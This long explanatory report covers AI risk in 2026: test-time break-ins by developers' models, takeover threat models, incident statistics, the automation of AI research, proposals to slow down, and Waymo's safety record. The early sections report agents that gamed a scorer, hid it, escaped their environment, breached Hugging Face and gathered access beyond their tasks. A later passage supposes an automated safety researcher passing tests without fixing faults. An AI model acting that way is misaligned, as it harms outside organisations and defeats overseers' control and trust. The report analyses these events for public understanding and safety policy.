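The break-in probably needed most of these conditions at once, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the blame. A weaker model would have failed in the same environment, and the same model with ordinary safeguards would probably have stayed within bounds much more often. But the conditions change at different speeds, so a company that keeps its test environments as secure as last year can still become less safe as its agents get better at finding the flaws.

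Nor was OpenAI the only company with this problem:

| Developer | What its models did | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and OpenAI's own research systems | Cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards |
| Anthropic | Breached three organisations; a malicious software package ran on 15 systems | Misconfigured cybersecurity tests from April onwards |
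| Meta | Hacked real-world systems | Testing before release |

The details of Anthropic's cases come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). All of these incidents happened during testing, so they are weak evidence of how often models attack anyone in ordinary use. But one company's carelessness cannot fully explain them. Testing has also become a source of risk, because developers have to remove some of a model's restraints to find out the most it can do.

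### A rehearsal for a takeover or a security failure

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three lectures on AI risk in Toronto in November 2026. In the published Hinton Lectures, Christiano and Wiblin say the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. The agents cheated, tried to hide it, escaped, broke into another company and finally gained control over part of their developer's systems. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

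In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano describes the harms so far from this and similar events as "very small-scale", but he worries about the same failure in a much more capable system. An agent that seeks a high score has a reason to control whoever awards it, and a sufficiently capable one might expect people to intervene and act first to stop them from intervening.

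Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He expects them to be more careful and hopes the real probability is much lower, but still considers it exceptionally high. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He says that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases supports such numbers. They are a well-informed person's judgement, and the July incident can't confirm them. He also thinks developers should probably slow down now because they may not be able to do so quickly enough later, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

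The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from controlling one company's computers to controlling much more. In his commentary on the interview, Zvi calls this a crux and doubts that many people believe it. He finds it plausible, but lists several ways such an episode could end better. An agent might stop once it had its reward, decide that the risk was too great, or do something that people noticed in time. In July the agents did little to avoid human attention, and crashed a service they relied on to communicate. A takeover would need agents that were better at staying hidden and had a reason to do so.

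In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), the security engineer Marius Horatau calls the incident a major failure of security operations rather than a finding about AI capability. People who build secure test environments have learned over 30 years to assume that something will eventually get out, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. The model was trained to find weaknesses, but OpenAI ran it in an environment that, in his view, was not built for hostile code. Other security specialists said much the same in July, according to Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian report based on TechCrunch. One of them, Jake Williams, blamed a huge failure of control by OpenAI.

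A good deal of evidence supports this interpretation. Hugging Face detected and ended the attack, no lasting harm has come to light, and OpenAI disclosed its mistakes and changed its procedures. Most of those changes are standard security practice, and OpenAI could have made them before July. If companies learn from accidents that do little harm, like this one, as airlines learned from crashes, the incident may have made a disaster less likely.

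Horatau's diagnosis is largely compatible with Christiano's. Most accidents with dangerous technology involve ordinary human mistakes, and the technology is dangerous because those mistakes can do so much harm. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts most of the mitigating facts, including the reduced safeguards, but still calls the behaviour misalignment because the agents tried to succeed at a task in a way nobody wanted. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

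Gary Marcus, who had criticized METR's graph, was somewhat reassured in July that the system had not set a goal of its own, but in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* he still called the hack a wake-up call. OpenAI's August account makes his point slightly less reassuring, because some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. They had not been assigned to do this, though it is still far from wanting to govern anyone.

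If the problem was mainly poor security, serious escapes should become rarer as companies install the barriers and monitors they lacked, but if training is producing agents that look for ways around any barrier, escapes should continue and become harder to detect. OpenAI's list of improvements isn't evidence that they work, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

### What incident counts can show

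Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*. That is a rise of 55%, too large to be chance. The total depends on several things at once:

incidents counted = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone reports

If the last two factors stay the same, incidents grow at the same rate as use. The table shows the predictions this gives for 2025 at different rates of growth in use.

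| Growth in use from 2024 to 2025 | Predicted incidents | Actual count compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 55% higher |
| 55% | 362 | The same |
| Doubled | 466 | 22% lower |
| Tripled | 699 | 48% lower |

AI use probably grew by much more than the 55% rise in incidents. OpenAI reported 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. If all AI use had grown at that rate and incidents had risen in proportion, there would have been about 621 incidents. The actual number was 42% lower. One chatbot is a rough proxy for everything from driverless cars to faked videos, but on this evidence the rise in incidents doesn't show that AI became more dangerous per use.

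The incident count doesn't show that AI became safer per use either, since the reporting rate may have changed. If people had reported 10% of incidents in 2024 and 15.5% in 2025, the count would have risen by 55% with no change in the actual number of incidents. The reporting rate could also have fallen if minor failures had become too familiar to make the news. The timing of reports also depends on when somebody looks for incidents. Anthropic's break-ins dated back to April 2026, but the company disclosed them only at the end of July, nine days after OpenAI's admission.

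Total harm to the public can rise even if the incident rate per use falls, as the expected-harm formula showed. A count of incidents also doesn't measure severity, because a chatbot's embarrassing answer and an attack on a hospital each count as one incident.

Incident counts can be arbitrary. A database could record the Hugging Face break-in as one campaign or as four breaches, since Horatau counts four affected organisations. Either way, the break-in would add about 1% or less to a yearly total the size of 2025's. It would have added the same amount if the agents had destroyed everything they could reach.

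## AI systems doing AI research

Most of the skills covered so far relate to one kind of harm, but skill at AI research relates to all of them, because a system with it can help build a successor that is better at hacking, biology and research itself. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, calls the handover of AI research to AI systems "AI R&D automation". *Recursive self-improvement* is the extreme case, in which no human needs to take part.

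AISI worries that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure what new models can do, judge the risks and test safeguards. Companies released four frontier models while researchers organised and ran the laboratory trial with biology novices. If the companies had worked twice as fast, they would have released about eight before the trial produced a result.

People disagree over whether recursive self-improvement has begun partly because they define it differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It is well under way by that definition, but no developer has reported a case that meets AISI's.

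### Why the last unsolved tasks set the pace

Suppose AI makes a fraction f of the research work s times faster and leaves the rest as slow as before. The whole then speeds up by:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster research can go overall. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes about 3.6 times faster (1 / (0.2 + 0.08)). Raising AI's share to 95% makes the whole about 6.9 times faster.

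| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If people still do a fifth of the work, AI can speed up research at most fivefold, however fast it is. But if AI is 100 times faster than people, raising its share of the work from 95% to 99% triples the overall pace. A developer could therefore see only a modest gain from automating most of its research, then a very large one once AI can do the last few tasks.

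The formula assumes the mix of work stays the same, but it will change. When code becomes easier to produce, engineers write more of it, including code nobody would have bothered to write before. The amount of code then grows much faster than the research it supports.

### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI now does.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
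|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Speed-up that a new Claude model achieves on a piece of training code | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| Agent work that an OpenAI researcher manages each day | About half a working day (early 2026) | Almost six working days (later in 2026) |

In Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), Michael Sellitto, who runs Anthropic's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, puts the share of research led by Claude at 3% by March. Claude "leads" a piece of research if it does the main part of the work under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the research. Sellitto thinks that models could train their successors without human oversight "as early as next year" if nobody intervenes.

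Two data points can't support much of a forecast. A straight line through the March and August figures rises 4.6 percentage points a month and reaches 100% in December 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same points passes 90% as early as March 2027. Both projections assume that the rest of the research is about as easy to hand over to AI as the first 25% was. METR's finding that models are weaker at judgement than at coding makes that doubtful.

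The share of research that Claude leads also doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no other help, the formula implies that research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with other work. According to Inc. Russia, AISI has reported that more than 90% of Anthropic's research work substantially involves AI. Doing that 90% 2.25 times as fast would double the overall pace.

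Anthropic reports that its engineers produce eight times as much code as they used to. Its *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Tom's Hardware points out that the company's figures were unaudited and came out days after it had filed to go public. Anthropic benefits from looking fast when it is about to sell shares, though it also wants the industry to slow down and so may not mind if the figures make AI look dangerous.

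AI agents' working hours at OpenAI have grown about twelvefold. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, using the agents in September would have cost about twice what the researchers were paid, excluding shares. These figures measure how much OpenAI uses the agents, and some of the agents' work may have been worthless.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in for more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

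### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

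Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation for the drop is that the index understated how good Anthropic's early models were, which would make the later growth look steeper than it was. METR also says that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In either case, part of the doubling would come from a low starting point. A third explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

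Much of the case that AI progress is accelerating depends on models that outsiders can't test. Zvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these unreleased models finished training between July and October.

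METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. This guess is much less certain than the conclusion about compute, because research methods, staff and data all changed over the same period.

In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model gave a far higher figure, putting themselves at around 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Under the formula, research would speed up only twofold if AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work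 and no faster at the rest.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised a similar doubt about an earlier claim. Taken literally, a fourfold productivity gain means the company would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely.

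Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In his statement, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details could show other developers how to go faster. When a House of Commons committee asked for the full report, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head in the UK and Ireland, refused for the same reason.

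The reason for withholding some of the evidence is good, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement with little way to test it. Zvi thinks METR is implying that the unpublished evidence is stronger than what it published. The unpublished evidence may also be harder to interpret. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together.

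### Anthropic's own estimate

Anthropic's public estimate, from August, was lower than METR's. The company said AI had greatly increased research speed, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

The private version of the same document was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used one of the private version's indicators to calculate that research had sped up 1.97 times.

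The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy contains an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had also criticised the company's February report, finding that the staff survey behind it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

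The two estimates are closer than they look because they measure different things. Anthropic was estimating how much faster its research goes than it would without AI. METR's headline figure compares the current pace of progress with the past pace, and includes causes other than AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI would be speeding up research by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7 times. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" could then be true even in October. In December, White wrote that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions.

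A threshold of two is hard to enforce when the best available estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3, because a company could cross it, measure carefully, and still report in good faith that it had not.

### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

Doubling the pace once is a big change, but progress would run away only if each improvement brought the next one sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 post for METR by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

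Evidence that AI speeds up research cannot settle whether progress will accelerate without also knowing how fast the problems are getting harder. Suppose that building one generation of AI takes 12 months, and that each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each generation is also 1.2 times as hard to build as the last, the next takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months, then 7.7, then 6.1. An unlimited number of generations would fit into five years, so this simple model must break down before then. If each generation is instead 1.8 times as hard to build, the next ones take 14.4 months and then 17.3, and progress slows even though AI does more of the work each time.

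METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. At the time of its study, AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

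*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of an AI's work on their own question. Still, the result fits METR's view that models are better at carrying out research than at judging it. In the formula, engineering belongs to the part that AI speeds up, while judgement belongs to the part that limits the overall speedup.

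Ramez Naam, the critic of METR's time-horizon chart, argues that an intelligence explosion should be visible in the results by now. In September he read OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures for March to October, which show agents roughly doubling their success rate on tasks of two to eight hours, although the two sets of results may not cover the same tasks. The public record as a whole supports his objection better. On Epoch's index, the best public models have improved at a fairly steady rate since 2024, and METR's estimate that includes all developers is only 1.4. Either the speed-up is recent and still mostly inside the companies, or it is smaller than Anthropic's data suggest. If the speed-up is real, models released in 2027 should rise clearly above the old trend.

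### The letter to the British prime minister

On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) sent Andy Burnham a letter about these developments, which the government published the next day. AISI's main claim is that on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it says it remains "highly uncertain". The Straits Times reports that AISI also finds "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

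AISI thinks the danger can begin before full automation. According to Inc. Russia's summary of its reasoning, if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems, and an error those systems miss could affect the development of later generations. This can happen while humans still set every research goal. Based on the table above, OpenAI may be close to this point, since a researcher who manages six days of agent work each day cannot read all of it.

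Governments may be late to learn what AI systems can do, because developers increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some models. A letter described in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* warns that signs of self-improvement may appear only once the process has begun.

The letter lists several things that could slow progress, including shortages of computing power and new training data. Another is that models cannot yet interpret ambiguous results on their own. The letter also acknowledges that many of its statistics are developers' internal estimates. These include the 26% from Anthropic, the six days of agent work from OpenAI and the comparison with researchers' pay.

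That reliance limits how much the letter adds. AISI tests models itself and has good evidence on cyberattacks, but on the pace of research it mostly repeats what the companies report. METR's study also used Anthropic's data. The accounts of acceleration from Anthropic, METR and AISI therefore all draw on Anthropic's records and are not three separate pieces of evidence, although METR and AISI examined those records with some independence.

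Burnham was less guarded than AISI, saying in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the world is "approaching a dangerous tipping point". He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. AISI plans to draft voluntary standards for monitoring models and disclosing how far companies have automated their research. These standards could at least produce figures checked by someone other than the developer.

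### Faster research on safety

The same automation could also help people make AI safer. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI hopes to build an AI researcher by March 2028 and intends it to advance both deep learning and alignment. A system that can run a thousand experiments on making a model better at hacking can also run as many on training a model to refuse to hack.

Whether faster safety research makes up for the danger of faster capability research depends on how much of each AI can speed up. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in capability research ten times faster, but only 50% of the work in safety research. Capability research would then go 3.6 times faster overall and safety research 1.8 times faster, so safeguards would improve faster than before but still fall further behind. If the percentages were reversed, safety would gain ground.

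Some safety work is well suited to automation because its results can be scored, as bug fixes can. If a model uses forbidden tools under pressure, an automated researcher can change the training, retest the model and keep whatever works. Hidden misalignment is harder, since no existing test would reliably show that a repair had worked. Models also did poorly on TASTE, Anthropic's test of judgement in safety research.

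If a program scores an automated safety researcher's repairs, the researcher might find a way to pass the test without fixing the fault. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company to fool a scorer. People would have to check the repairs with tests the researcher had never seen, which would take some of the human time that automation was supposed to save.

### The dispute over slowing down

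Amodei concludes from these facts that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety measures can catch up. His company, Anthropic, had moved towards this position over several months. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June the company wanted AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their successors. Anthropic said then that it would slow down only if its rivals verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who leads.

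In a second essay, published around the end of November, Amodei set out five measures that he wants companies to adopt voluntarily and governments eventually to require. Companies would assess risks from the start of training, even for models they never release. Government laboratories and other outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies as bank supervisors do inside banks. Governments could pause training or deployment. Under the fifth measure, a speed limit, companies would wait between finishing a model and using it to build a more capable one. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days, while Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the industry.

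If a new internal model takes 45 days, roughly the pace of the three models METR heard about, waiting a further 14 days would cut the number of models per year by at most 24%. That would undo less than half of a doubling in pace. A 60-day wait would cut the number by up to 57%, and a 90-day wait by up to 67%. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could continue with older models during the wait. Anthropic's present commitment is therefore mainly a chance to run more checks, and only a longer wait would bring research back to its earlier pace.

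Critics quoted by The Indian Express find it contradictory that Anthropic warns about acceleration while accelerating. The criticism is partly fair, since the doubling that METR measured overlapped with Amodei's first call to slow down. But the company has since slowed down slightly without waiting for anyone else. On 30 November, Amodei said it was delaying the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

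Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in September that developers need to pace frontier development, and he supported giving independent evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. It has since proposed a way to measure progress across the industry, which Zvi describes in *AI #197*. Developers would publish the *perplexity* of their base models, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Perplexity is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, but it would miss much of what models gain in later training, when agents learn to use tools.

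In September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If each company holds back a model when its tests turn up a problem, the industry can keep developing models and still avoid the worst releases. Delaying a release works for risks that begin with release, but it does much less about models that a company uses internally to build the next one, because the company can keep using them during the delay.

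Donald Trump rejects the idea of a slowdown outright. He has made winning the AI race against China a priority, and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The argument about China is serious, because if only one country slowed down, the other would take the lead. Anthropic made a similar point about companies in June. But the argument supports a slowdown that both countries can verify at least as well as it supports no slowdown. A president can also respond only to what he knows about, and a few companies hold most of the evidence on how fast this research is going.

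## Driverless cars and the view that adoption decides the outcome

Bad driving can kill someone within seconds, but driving is the skill in which increasingly capable AI has the best measured safety record. Most of that record comes from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use driverless cars as an example of their wider claim that how people adopt AI matters more than what it can do.

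### Crash rates with and without a driver

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. They found 85% fewer serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. At least five of the six authors work for Waymo, which has since extended the comparison on its website using the same methods.

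The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. Its report *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas and years.

| Source | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 85% fewer serious injuries |
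| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting to police, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million (to June 2026) | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, 82% fewer injury crashes |

The two figures for injury crashes match closely, which is reassuring. But they are not fully independent, because both rely on crash reports that Waymo files with the federal government and on mileage that it chooses to publish.

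Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the IIHS researchers read the descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, compared with about 200 expected from human drivers. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be from about 59% to 75%, and the researchers' judgements about which crashes to keep add to the uncertainty.

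The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo classes a case as unknown until it obtains the police report, so the count may rise. Nine such crashes would still have been an 84% reduction. Deaths are even rarer, and there are too few data to calculate a separate rate for them.

### Choosing the human baseline

Waymo builds its baseline for human drivers from police records and traffic data for the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the count of human drivers' injury crashes upward, because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

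The size of the reduction also depends on the city. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human baselines are 6.71 and 2.49. The 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore owes a lot to a high baseline, and would be 73% against the Los Angeles baseline. In its summary of the study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS reports a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco for all police-reportable crashes, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, the rate was 4% higher than for humans.

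Human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many of them drive old cars. Waymo says that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Comparing its cars with all human drivers is right for a city deciding whether to allow the service, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a taxi needs a tougher comparison, which insurance data partly provide. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for people in the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

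Empty taxis also complicate the comparison, since they have no passengers to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52.1% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28.1% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and 65.6% of those with human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, someone was hurt in 43.8% of crashes. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity.

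Waymo's advantage remains under some fairly harsh assumptions. As a rough test, if all driverless crashes had caused injuries as often as those with a passenger did, injury crashes would be 56% more common and Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to about 72%. Also dropping the correction for unreported human crashes would lower it to about 59%.

Teoh and colleagues found little sign that Waymo's cars were shifting crashes onto other people, for example by braking so abruptly that the driver behind hit them. The cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often.

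These results are weak evidence about other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage. They also do not cover freeways, because Waymo's human baseline uses only surface streets. Another Waymo paper, *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), has since provided freeway baselines for future comparisons.

### From the software to the road

Waymo introduced its driverless cars city by city, so its software never had to be safe everywhere at once. In 2018, it became the first company allowed to test cars in California without a safety driver. The state required companies with such a permit to notify local governments, coordinate with the police and monitor the cars at all times, according to *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018). Waymo opened to the public first in Phoenix, then in San Francisco in 2022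 and Los Angeles in 2023.

California's current rules keep this order. Companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to offer a service, as Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Each stage requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, which is enough to reveal major faults but far too little to prove safety. At the human crash rate in Waymo's data, a driver would average about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance, so a driver five times as dangerous could easily finish without one. Emergency officials can also declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave, according to Sierra Daily News.

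Crash reports, which California has required since 2014 and the federal government since 2021, let regulators monitor the cars once they are on the road. Liability also gives the company a reason to prevent crashes, because claims cost it money and there is no driver to share the blame.

Regulators can also withdraw permission. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that on 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo says the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Is Banned From California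 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued service on surface streets.

The regulator acted on near misses, before anyone was hurt, and withdrew only the riskiest part of the permit. But Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, so its first repair had not worked. Waymo had also recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations came after the company said its fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations for such violations since March 2026.

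A fleet can therefore have a low average crash rate and still have a dangerous fault that shows up only in a rare situation. Because the cars run much the same software, they can all have the same fault, as happened when three cars entered the same closure. The shared software also means that one successful repair can fix every car.

The total number of crashes can also rise while the service gets safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, but the company's crash rate per million miles is falling. If Waymo rides replace trips with human drivers, the city should have fewer crashes overall. The benefit is smaller if they replace bus rides or add trips that nobody would otherwise have made.

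Less careful companies did not last. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 despite having a safety driver, and Uber later sold its self-driving unit. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business the following year.

Driving is a favourable case for two reasons. Most of the skill is in not hitting things, so a better driver is almost by definition a safer one, which is not true of a better hacker. Crashes are also visible, can be traced to a known owner and usually harm only a few people, so companies and regulators can learn from mistakes without a catastrophe.

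### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people kept control of them. They present this view as both a prediction and advice on how to treat AI.

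Their argument starts by distinguishing capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A high test score does not give a program this power. A program that could run a power station has no power over one until somebody connects it to the controls. On this view, the main task is to stop capability from turning into power that nobody can check, and people can work on that however capable the program is.

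They then divide the spread of a technology into stages. The middle column below comes from slides by Narayanan, and the right-hand column applies the same stages to cars.

| Stage | Language models | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Large language models | Software that can drive |
| Application in a product | An AI code editor | A taxi with sensors and remote support |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | The first riders in Phoenix |
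| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | New permits, insurance and police procedures |

Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go, and a better method removes only the first limit. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and work around them, which took decades. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. The delay is not due to a lack of better computers.

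People who hold this view expect adoption to be slowest where errors could do serious harm. Companies and regulators in those fields want evidence from real use, and they can gather it only by expanding in small steps. Waymo's history fits this expectation well. It took 11 years to go from a research project to a public driverless service, and 17 years after it began, it still operates in only 15 metropolitan areas.

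Many people who worry about AI want to solve alignment first, so that systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control systems without solving alignment, through measures such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving a program only the access it needs. In the guide, they write that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. Waymo's permits work this way, since the DMV could ban the software from freeways without knowing what goals it was pursuing.

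They prefer policies that build resilience to policies that restrict who may build or hold powerful models. A resilient society can absorb a harm and recover from it, for example because it has secure software, good emergency services and regulators with enough expertise. They think these restrictions are hard to enforce and leave a few companies in charge of a technology that everybody depends on, so that one failure could affect everyone. Narayanan told O'Reilly that safety requires no extraordinary steps such as pausing AI or banning open models.

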